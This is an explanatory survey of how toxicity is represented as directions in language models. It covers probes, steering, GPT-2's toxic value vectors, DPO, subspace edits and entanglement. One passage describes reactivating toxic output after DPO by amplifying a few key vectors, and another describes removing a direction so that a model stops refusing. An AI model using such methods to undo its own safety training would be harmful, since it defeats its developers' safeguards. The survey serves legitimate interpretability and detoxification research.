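# Linear Representations of Toxicity in Language Models and the Effect of Toxic Training Data

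## What it means for a language model to represent toxicity

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from large collections of writing. Most of this writing comes from the web, and it includes insults, slurs and hate speech. Researchers call rude, disrespectful or hateful language toxic. A model trained on enough toxic text can produce it. The model also represents toxicity, meaning that the numbers it computes while processing text differ systematically between insults and polite remarks. Part of that difference lies along a single direction in the space of those numbers. This direction can overlap with the directions of unrelated concepts. The amount of overlap may depend on how much toxic text the training data contained, which matters when developers decide whether to filter that text out.

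### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector x that it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

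y = x + (sum of the heads' outputs)

next x = y + MLP(y)

The residual stream is the running total, at each token position, of the token's embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. An activation is a vector the model computes at a given layer and position. Researchers can read activations from the residual stream or from the output of a single attention head.

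The computations of the heads and MLP blocks depend on the model's weights, which it learns in training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over billions or trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers choose the data mixture for this stage, which is the proportion of web pages, books, code, forum posts and other sources. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in a similar style and tone, even if the text is hostile.

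Post-training is what developers do to the base model after pretraining to shape its behaviour. Usually they train it further on examples of good answers or on people's preferences between answers. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the main experiment on toxic pretraining data, also counts putting an instruction in the prompt and editing the activations while the model writes, although neither changes the weights.

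### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being toxic or in French. A linear representation encodes a feature as a direction in activation space. This is easiest to see in a toy model whose activations have only two numbers.

Suppose toxicity lies along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. An insult produces the activation (1, 3) and a friendly remark produces (2, −1). The toxicity of each is the dot product of its activation with v, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The insult gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0, and the friendly remark gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

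Suppose the direction for being in French is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. The insult has a reading of −1.0 along this direction and the friendly remark has 2.2, so the friendly remark is the one in French. Because the two directions are perpendicular, moving an activation along one doesn't change its reading along the other. A plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a third feature must partly align with at least one of them. Real models seem to store far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature's entanglement is how closely its direction aligns with that of its nearest neighbour.

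Researchers can look for a candidate for v by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. They run labelled texts through the model, collect an activation a for each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b is positive for toxic texts and negative for the others. In the toy model, w = v and b = −1.5 would work, since the insult scores 1.5 and the friendly remark −1.1. They then test the probe on new texts. High accuracy on these texts means that a flat boundary in activation space separates toxic from non-toxic text. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information when it writes, and the accuracy may come from any difference between the two sets of texts, including quirks of the labelling.

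Steering runs the other way. Instead of reading a direction, the researcher pushes along it while the model generates text:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With a strength of −2, the insult's activation moves from (1, 3) to (−0.2, 1.4). Its toxicity reading drops from 3.0 to 1.0, and its French reading stays at −1.0, as intended. If the French direction were instead (1, 0), which overlaps with v, the same push would lower the French reading from 1.0 to −0.2. Li and colleagues are interested in overlap because the more a toxicity direction shares with other features, the more a push against toxicity damages them. Steering relies on the hypothesis that models store features as directions, which a good deal of earlier work supports.

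### What counts as toxic

Probes need labels, and a steered model's output must be judged for toxicity. Researchers have mostly judged toxicity with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, shows no respect or is unreasonable, and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Li and colleagues adopt that definition. Most researchers call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5.

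A Perspective API score looks like a probability, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one, citing Jigsaw's calibration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, disputes this because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for that collection, and an ordinary corpus differed from it only in having 2 toxic texts per 100. A text with a score of 0.8 in the ordinary corpus would then have roughly an 8% chance of being toxic. Scores are therefore safer for comparing two models than for stating how much toxic text a model produces.

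Even comparisons between scores can be unreliable if the scores were produced on different dates, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

The classifier is also biased. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or how they worked, so outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their cause. The public definition of toxicity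 requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotation scheme required only one of the two.

The scores are still usable, but they agree less closely with human judgments on machine-written text, which is what the steering experiments use them to measure. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 web documents, but only 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

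Perspective API is also about to shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and February 2026 as the cut-off for new usage requests. As of October 2026, only existing users can still send it texts. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with the tool that produced the older results. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which preserve a baseline.

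Human labels are the alternative to Perspective scores. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published two large sets of labeled comments through public competitions, about 160,000 from Wikipedia and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Researchers often train probes and classifiers on them. Most of the labels come from people applying Jigsaw's own idea of toxicity, so agreement between the labels and Perspective is weaker evidence that Perspective is accurate than it seems.

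Web comments that mention minorities are so often abusive that a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with 274,186 statements written by the language model GPT-3 about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. Each group has nearly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements, and about 98% of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. A probe that detects only swearwords, or only mentions of a group, will therefore fail on this set.

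ToxiGen's default labels are noisy because they record whether the prompt was meant to make GPT-3 produce toxic or benign text. In a check on 125 prompts using ordinary sampling, human raters agreed with the label for 95% of the statements meant to be benign but only 68% of those meant to be toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore also collected ratings of harm from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 3 as toxic. Three raters judged each of the 792 statements in a test set. All three agreed on the category for 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed for 93%. This level of agreement is about normal for ratings of hate speech, and it limits how meaningful the accuracy of any probe trained on such ratings can be.

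RealToxicityPrompts tests what a model writes. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. Half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 by design, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, because the offensive part is usually in one half of the sentence. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the standard protocol, in which the model continues each prompt, Perspective scores the continuation, and researchers report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

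Results from this protocol depend heavily on how many continuations are sampled per prompt. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), a small replication with one continuation per prompt, reported about 4%. The two figures may be consistent, because a modest risk on each continuation adds up over 25 of them.

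### A clean corpus and a toxic one

To study how toxic text affects a model, Li and colleagues used C4 as the clean data and an archive of 4chan posts as the toxic data. However, C4 contains some toxic text, and not all of the 4chan posts are toxic.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its filters, which drop lines that don't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages not confidently identified as English, and pages with any word from a list of "bad" words first compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. About 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens remain. The word list alone removed about 30 million documents.

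The blocklist used to filter C4 is crude. When Dodge and colleagues clustered a sample of the removed pages by topic, the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of them, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science or law. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also fails to remove hateful pages that avoid the listed words. C4 is therefore low in explicit toxicity but may still contain the politely worded kind that ToxiGen collects.

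The toxic corpus comes from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, where posting is anonymous by default and moderation is minimal. 4chan deletes old threads within days, but Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, archived 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019 and ran those with text through Perspective. Only 37% of the posts scored above 0.5, although Li and colleagues describe 4chan as "(almost) completely toxic". Perspective may well undercount toxicity on /pol/, because it misses coded language, which is very common there. If the 37% figure is accurate, and one post in ten in a corpus came from /pol/, toxic /pol/ posts would make up less than 4% of the corpus.

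Papasavva and colleagues also found discussion of elections and immigration, memes, and a great deal of the board's own slang on /pol/. A model trained on the archive is exposed to all of this, so an effect of adding 4chan data is not necessarily due to its toxicity.

### Why developers filter, and what filtering might cost

The argument for removing toxic text before pretraining is that models imitate their training text. When Gehman and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 on non-toxic web documents, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of swearwords during generation only lowered it to 43%, and further pretraining on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Results like these suggest that toxic output comes from the training text, and Gehman and colleagues called for better selection of that text. Many developers were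 already filtering or soon began to, some with word lists and some with Perspective.

One objection to such filters is that they also remove writing by people who weren't being abusive, as the figures for C4 show. Hartmann and colleagues add that when developers use Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the finished model, the grade can't show what the filter removed.

Another objection to removing toxic text from the training data is that it may damage the model's internal concept of toxicity. If a model has been trained on very little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may be faint and overlap with the directions for more common features. This could be a problem because developers usually rely on post-training to make a base model civil before release, and some post-training methods have to locate toxicity in the model before they can suppress it.

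Li and colleagues conclude that, at least in small models, including 4chan posts in the pretraining data leads to a linear representation of toxicity that probes can read more accurately. These models wrote more toxic text by default, but steering and other post-training methods made them less toxic than models pretrained on C4 alone and treated with the same methods.

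## How a toxicity direction is found and what it contains

Researchers have to estimate a language model's toxicity direction because the model doesn't come with a list of its features. The result depends on the texts they compare, the layer they read and the calculation they use. A vector that detects toxic text very well can still work poorly when subtracted from the model's activations to make its writing less toxic. A single vector may also leave out much of what people mean by toxic.

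### Ways to obtain a direction

The weights w of a linear probe are a common choice, because they already form a vector in activation space.

A difference of means needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the toxic texts, does the same for the non-toxic texts, and subtracts:

d = mean(toxic) − mean(non-toxic)

The direction d includes every average difference between the two sets. If the toxic texts come from a gaming forum and the others from an encyclopedia, d will point partly towards games. Using pairs of texts that differ only in toxicity reduces this problem, because whatever the two texts share cancels out in the subtraction.

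Such pairs are rare in real data, so researchers construct them. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) worked with BERT, a model that encodes text rather than generating it. They used a classifier to find the word that contributed most to each toxic comment's toxicity, replaced it with [MASK], BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, and repeated this until the estimated probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. For example, "You're a complete idiot" became "You're a complete [MASK]". They then subtracted the masked comment's activation from the original's to get one difference vector per comment. The placeholder is an imperfect substitute for a polite word because the difference vector also reflects the gap in the masked sentence.

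A researcher with many difference vectors can average them or use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is similar but doesn't subtract the average first. Both methods give an ordered list of directions, which is useful if toxicity occupies a subspace, but the researcher has to decide how many to keep.

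The model's own weights are another source of directions. The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = g(x·kᵢ)

Here x is the block's input, each kᵢ is a key vector, each vᵢ is the corresponding value vector, and g is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. If the input points along a key vector, the block adds a large multiple of the corresponding value vector to the residual stream. To find out what a value vector does, researchers take its dot product with the output vector of every word in the vocabulary. Adding the value vector makes the words with the highest dot products more probable.

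A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which suits a model that stores features in superposition. The autoencoder is trained without toxicity labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards which entries relate to toxicity. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) subtracted each entry's average activation on neutral texts from its average on toxic texts and kept the entries with the largest gaps. They then added the directions of these entries and scaled the sum to length one. This is close to a difference of means in new coordinates, with the small differences discarded. The formula does not give more weight to the entries that best distinguish toxicity, although the paper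 describes the sum as favouring them.

### Detecting toxicity and writing it

A toy example shows why a probe and a difference of means can disagree. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and toxicity adds (2, 0) to it. Informality adds n × (1, 1), where n has a variance of 4 among both toxic and non-toxic texts. The first number also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The two groups of texts are equally informal on average, so the difference of means is d = (2, 0), which is the vector the model adds to represent toxicity.

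This direction detects toxicity poorly because the first number mixes toxicity with informality. Within each group, that number has a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the group means are only 2 apart. If the variation is normal and the groups are the same size, the best cut-off classifies 67% of texts correctly. The second number depends only on informality, so subtracting it from the first cancels the informality out. A reading along (1, −1) keeps the gap of 2 and has a standard deviation of only 1, which raises the accuracy to 84%.

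The same reasoning gives a general formula. A reading w·a separates the group means by w·d, and its variance within each group is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The best detector makes (w·d)² as large as possible relative to wᵀΣw. At the maximum, Σw points along d, which means that up to a scaling factor

w = Σ⁻¹ × (mean toxic − mean non-toxic)

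This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, a logistic probe with enough training data converges on the same direction. In the example, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the formula gives w = (2, −2), at an angle of 45 degrees to d. In general, w and d point the same way only in special cases, such as when all coordinates vary equally and independently.

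The difference between d and the probe's weights w matters for steering. Subtracting d from a toxic text's activation removes exactly what toxicity added. Subtracting w moves the activation by (−2, +2), which equals −4 along the toxicity direction plus two units of informality. This removes twice as much toxicity as there was and makes the text more informal. Some of the harm that steering does to unrelated features can therefore come from using a probe's weights as the steering vector. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix turns it back into d.

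However, a difference of means isn't always the writing direction either. If the toxic texts in the example were one unit more informal on average, d would be (3, 1), and subtracting it would remove informality along with the toxicity. Real toxic comments tend to be informal, so this is probably a problem in practice.

### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used both a probe and value vectors to study GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, and later researchers have built on or disputed their account. The model is small and old, with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Its activations have 1,024 dimensions, and each layer has 4,096 value vectors, about 98,000 in total.

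Lee and colleagues used 561,808 comments from Jigsaw, nine tenths to train their probe and a tenth to validate it. The probe's input was the residual stream in the last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a comment. The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most comments in Jigsaw's collections are harmless. If nine in ten were, a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be 90% accurate. The words closest to the probe's vector are obscenities and crude insults.

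They then compared the probe's vector with every value vector by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They kept the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's vector. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

These vectors promote different kinds of words. One in layer 19 makes common swearwords more probable, along with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 does the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 for "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Another vector in layer 19 promotes almost only sexual words. When Lee and colleagues applied SVD to the 128 vectors, the first direction corresponded to general abuse, the second to sexual terms, and the third to sexualised words about women, which they attribute to the dataset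 and the model. Toxicity in GPT-2, as they use the term, therefore includes contempt, obscenity and sex, although a text about sex need not be rude.

They also search for value vectors that write toxicity by measuring each vector's similarity to a probe, which detects toxicity. As in the toy example, a probe can tilt away from the writing direction to cancel out other features, so the search may have missed some value vectors that write toxic words.

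To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably produce toxic text. While the model wrote, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the residual stream in the last layer. The average Perspective toxicity score was 0.453 without intervention. It fell to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's vector, 0.268 with the first SVD direction and 0.305 with a single value vector from layer 19. They chose the multiples so that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about the same amount in each case, from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6. The probe's vector lowered toxicity the most, so a vector that detects toxic text can also steer this model away from writing it.

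When the layer 19 vector was subtracted, GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" and "Holy" with "Cow". These continuations suggest that the subtraction mostly lowers the scores of words whose embeddings point in a similar direction to the vector, since the model does little further computation after layer 19. Swearwords become less likely but are not ruled out. The result shows that the direction influences word choice, but not that earlier layers use it to work out what to say.

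### What DPO changes

Lee and colleagues compared these subtractions with direct preference optimization (DPO), a post-training method that changes the model's weights. DPO uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred continuation, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Let N be the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average over all pairs of

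loss = −log sigmoid(β log P − β log N)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model moves away from the copy. At the start, P and N both equal 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuations become more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

Lee and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. They took GPT-2's ordinary continuations as the preferred ones and generated the rejected ones by steering GPT-2 towards a high score on their own probe. They made 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000. The resulting model scored 0.208 on the toxic prompts at a perplexity of 23.3, better than any of the subtractions.

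DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic value vectors fired less often after DPO, and on the same prompts, the coefficients mᵢ of the most toxic ones were clearly lower.

DPO makes the toxic vectors less active by changing the inputs to the MLP blocks. A value vector is active only when the residual stream is in the region where its key vector gives a positive coefficient. After DPO, the residual stream had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the regions that activate the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and traced it to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These changes still produce the offset because the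 function g in GPT-2 gives a small negative coefficient for most inactive vectors. Multiplying a change by a negative coefficient reverses its effect on the residual stream, and thousands of these small effects add up. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widely spread because DPO penalises drift from the original model.

If the toxic vectors are still in place, they should be easy to reactivate. Lee and colleagues took the seven value vectors most similar to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten, so that inputs near the edge of a toxic region produced much larger coefficients. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above the original GPT-2's, and perplexity didn't increase. In this model, DPO had trained the network to bypass its toxic vectors without removing them, which may help explain why people can so easily undo post-training in other models.

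### One direction or several

Lee and colleagues' 128 vectors point in several directions, and Wang, Sudhakar and Ji had proposed a toxic subspace three years earlier. They tested it by removing the part of each sentence's activation that lay inside the subspace, then checking whether a classifier could still recognise toxic sentences. They report that almost no toxic representations remained, and that the subspace carried over to several collections of comments. They did not generate text, because they wanted to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of turning activations back into words. Their result is therefore about what BERT's activations contain, and they did not test how removing the subspace would affect a model that generates text.

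*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that generate text. The researchers treat a sentence's activation as the sum of a part for very frequent words, a part for toxicity, a part for topic and some noise. The two sentences in a pair share a topic, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the toxic part and some of the frequent-word part. To remove the frequent-word part, they subtract each difference vector's component along μ, the mean activation of the non-toxic sentences. They then apply SVD to the resulting vectors.

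In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the tokens closest to μ are commas, "the" and "and". The first two SVD directions correspond to swearwords and insults, the third to words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to "nation" and "empire". Uppaal and colleagues kept the first two, although the second also corresponds to "really" and "kinda", which are informal but not toxic.

Instead of steering the model as it writes, Uppaal and colleagues edited its weights once. For unit vectors v₁ and v₂ that span the toxic subspace, the edit is

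new W = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − v₂v₂ᵀ) × old W

where W holds a layer's value vectors. It removes the part of every value vector that lies in the subspace, so the MLP block can no longer write there. Using 500 pairs, they lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.48 to 0.27, as scored by the open-source classifier Detoxify. DPO with 2,000 pairs reached only 0.36, though it left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.9, while the edit raised it from 29.7 to 32.5. Skipping the removal of μ brought toxicity down to 0.10, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense. A low toxicity score is worth little without a check on the rest of the text.

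The edit still worked about as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its difference vector, which doesn't change the axes that SVD finds. DPO uses the labels to determine which continuation to prefer, and it performed much worse when they were swapped.

In a simplified model, Uppaal and colleagues show that the first step of DPO also depends on differences between toxic and non-toxic activations. This step averages out the noise in those differences over many pairs, while SVD extracts the main directions at once. In GPT-2, the first DPO update overlapped with their subspace far more than a random matrix did, especially in later layers. However, they used Lee and colleagues' pairs, whose toxic examples were generated by steering GPT-2 with the probe, so we should expect some agreement between the probe,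 the subspace and DPO.

In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) object to representing toxicity as a list of toxic vectors or as a separate subspace for each layer. When they extracted the top direction from each layer of GPT-2 medium, the middle layers gave swearwords and sexual terms, but the first two layers gave unrelated words such as "Painter" and "court", and the last gave single letters and punctuation. Editing every layer with its own direction therefore removes something other than toxicity from many of them. The most toxic directions, from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, were nearly parallel.

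Duan and colleagues conclude that the layers share one toxic subspace. To find it, they collect candidate directions from all layers and score each by how many of its top words appear on a list of bad words. They keep the directions with high scores, reduce them to a few principal components, and remove those components from the value vectors of many layers. The table lists toxicity scores, again from Detoxify, for DPO, for Uppaal and colleagues' method, and for removing the shared subspace.

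| Model | Unedited | DPO | Subspace per layer | Shared subspace | Dimensions of shared subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 | 0.363 | 0.268 | 0.208 | 4 of 1,024 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 5 of 4,096 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 0.352 | 21 of 4,096 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.271 | 45 of 4,096 |

The shared subspace did best in all four models, at about the same perplexity as the subspaces per layer, which is decent evidence that the middle and later layers share a subspace. Another argument for sharing is weaker. Adding 100 times the layer 14 direction to average activations from layers 1 and 24 made swearwords the closest words to the result. But a large enough multiple of a vector that points at swearwords will do this at almost any layer, whether or not the layer uses that vector. The edit is also risky in early layers.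 In Mistral 7B, starting it at layer 2 raised perplexity to 232, while starting it at layer 3 gave 9.7.

The counts in the last column of the table depend on the threshold for a toxic direction and on how much variation the components must explain, so they don't measure the true size of toxicity in each model. Uppaal and colleagues settled on two dimensions for the same GPT-2 model. The list of bad words also favours directions for profanity over those for the politely worded hostility in ToxiGen. In OPT and Mistral, the strongest directions include "male", "female" and "biological" alongside sexual terms. Removing these directions could change how the models write about sex and gender in general, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles might not reveal the change.

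The best direction might vary between inputs if toxicity takes different forms in different contexts. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering the outputs of selected attention heads. The global version adds the same vector to a head's output for every input, based on the average difference between non-toxic and toxic texts. The local version finds the examples most similar to the current input, averages their differences, giving closer examples more weight, and mixes in a quarter of the global vector for stability.

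On prompts derived from ToxiGen, Llama 3 8B had a toxicity score of 0.250 without steering, 0.183 with the global vectors and 0.173 with local vectors based on 256 neighbours. Perplexity was 14.8 with the local vectors and 13.0 with the global ones. With 64 neighbours the toxicity score was 0.236, much worse than with the global vectors. If toxicity came in many distinct varieties, using only the closest neighbours should help. The experiment therefore offers little support for input-specific directions, but it doesn't rule them out, because smaller samples also give noisier averages.

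Sparse autoencoders could in principle separate kinds of toxicity, since each dictionary entry has its own direction. Eshraghi and colleagues merge the selected entries into one vector, which effectively reduces toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with it at a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering at every token. Their results don't show whether the separate entries represent different things. For now, the evidence is consistent with one strong direction for swearing and abuse, shared across the middle and later layers, with several weaker ones around it.

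### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect toxicity from a direction that the model never uses when it generates text. Activations carry much information about which words a text contains, so the probe may simply be detecting swearwords. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji removed a subspace and found that a classifier then failed, but this result also doesn't show that the model uses the subspace to generate text.

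Evidence of use has to come from changing the direction and looking at the output. A researcher can steer along the direction and see whether the text becomes more toxic, and more so with a stronger push. This shows that the direction is enough to produce toxicity. The researcher can also remove it, which for a unit vector r means

new activation = old activation − (old activation · r) × r

at every layer and token position. If the model then writes less toxic text and remains fluent, it was relying on the direction. Random directions make a useful comparison, because almost any large disturbance changes a model's output somehow. Duan and colleagues included this control. Removing random subspaces of the same size hardly lowered toxicity, and sometimes raised it.

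When Duan and colleagues amplified Lee and colleagues' toxic value vectors tenfold, toxicity rose quickly, but suppressing the same vectors lowered it by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them didn't help. So the toxic vectors are enough to cause toxic output, but the model can produce it without them. Some value vectors that look harmless promote swearwords when their coefficient is negative, which gives the model other ways to write along the toxic direction. This complicates Lee and colleagues' account of DPO, because avoiding the toxic vectors can hardly be the whole reason DPO works if suppressing them directly has so little effect.

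Removing a direction can also fail to have the intended effect. In an appendix to *From Directions to Cones* (2025), Yu, Bulusu and colleagues describe trying to find a toxicity direction with ToxiGen. They planned to extend one valid direction to a cone, a set of directions that all have the same effect on the model. One candidate was derived from the difference between the activations of a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't, but removing it made the output unintelligible. Removing a difference of means stopped the model from outright refusing requests, but the model still wouldn't write anything toxic. They concluded that they had no valid direction and gave up on the cone.

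A toxicity direction may still exist despite this failure. The paper's main experiments use models that post-training has taught to refuse harmful requests, and in such a model, texts about minorities may activate representations of refusal as well as toxicity. The difference of means seems to have captured some of the refusal. It is also unclear why removing a model's representation of toxicity should make it write toxic text. The appendix gives no scores, and it reports a similar failure for sentiment, even though earlier researchers had found a sentiment direction. Still, the failure is a reason for caution about the successes with GPT-2, where a toxicity direction could do well by representing only swearwords.

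CausalDetox gives another reason to distrust probe accuracy. Researchers usually choose which attention heads to steer by training a probe on each one and taking the heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a text would be toxic if a head's feature were present and not toxic if it were absent. Steering the heads with the highest estimates gave a lower average toxicity score than steering those with the most accurate probes in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. On the ToxiGen prompts, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 0.183 instead of 0.208. However, several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, and when people rated 60 outputs from each method, the methods differed by about one output. Wang and colleagues compute the estimate from observed activations with a linear model, correcting for shared topics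 and style, and don't claim that it fully identifies cause and effect.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to raise this estimate, aiming to concentrate toxicity in the selected heads. Steering 36 heads then lowered the toxicity score to 0.169, compared with 0.183 for the same steering without fine-tuning, at the same perplexity. This is a small result from one model, but it is what we would expect if a more concentrated representation of toxicity is easier to steer. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for why their models trained with 4chan data responded so well to steering.

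## How entanglement is measured and which concepts overlap with toxicity

Steering a model away from toxicity also shifts every feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to the toxicity direction. Li and colleagues call their measure of this overlap entanglement, and much of their argument for toxic training data rests on the claim that such data lowers it. But they computed entanglement only for a toy transformer with 12 known features. For their 1-billion-parameter models, they report probe accuracy instead. The evidence from larger models comes from other researchers, who compared pairs of directions, steered one behaviour and tested others, or deleted weights. Most of them studied harmful requests, such as a polite question about making a bomb, rather than toxic language.

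### The largest cosine

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the directions of all the features under study, each of length one. The entanglement of feature i is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine similarity. Entanglement is therefore 0 if a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

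The formula takes the absolute value of the cosine because opposite directions still affect each other. If two directions have a cosine of −1, a push along one changes the reading of the other by the full amount, with the sign reversed. Li and colleagues add that anyone can redefine a feature as its antonym. If politeness points exactly away from toxicity, impoliteness points exactly along it, and choosing one name over the other shouldn't change the result.

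Suppose a model represents sarcasm along a direction whose cosine with the toxicity direction v is 0.8. Shifting an activation by 5 along v changes its sarcasm reading by 5 × 0.8 = 4. With a cosine of 0.43, the change would be 5 × 0.43 = 2.15. Both cosines come from the toy transformer, whose features had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The lowest average that 12 features can have in its four dimensions is 0.43.

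A researcher who knows n can avoid this side effect by removing from v the part that lies along n:

u = v − 0.8n

Since u is perpendicular to n, a shift along u leaves the sarcasm reading unchanged. But the cosine between u and v is only 0.6, so a shift of 5 along u changes the toxicity reading by 3, while the same shift along v would change it by 5. A shift of about 8.3 along u would give the full effect but do more damage to any third feature that overlaps with u. If the cosine between v and n were 0.43, the same correction would keep 90% of the effect.

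The correction can also spare only a limited number of independent neighbours, because each one removes a dimension from the directions still available. A model in superposition has more features than dimensions.

### What the number depends on

Entanglement is a maximum over a list of features, so adding a feature can raise it but never lower it. Li and colleagues could list every feature of the toy transformer because they had generated its training data, but nobody has such a list for a real language model. The measure also depends on which features are counted as separate. "Insulting" would probably have a cosine near 1 with toxicity, but nobody would object if a push against toxicity also made a text less insulting. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, a feature with one neighbour at 0.8 gets a worse score than a feature with fifty neighbours at 0.3, even though a shift of 5 along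 the second feature would move all fifty neighbours by 1.5.

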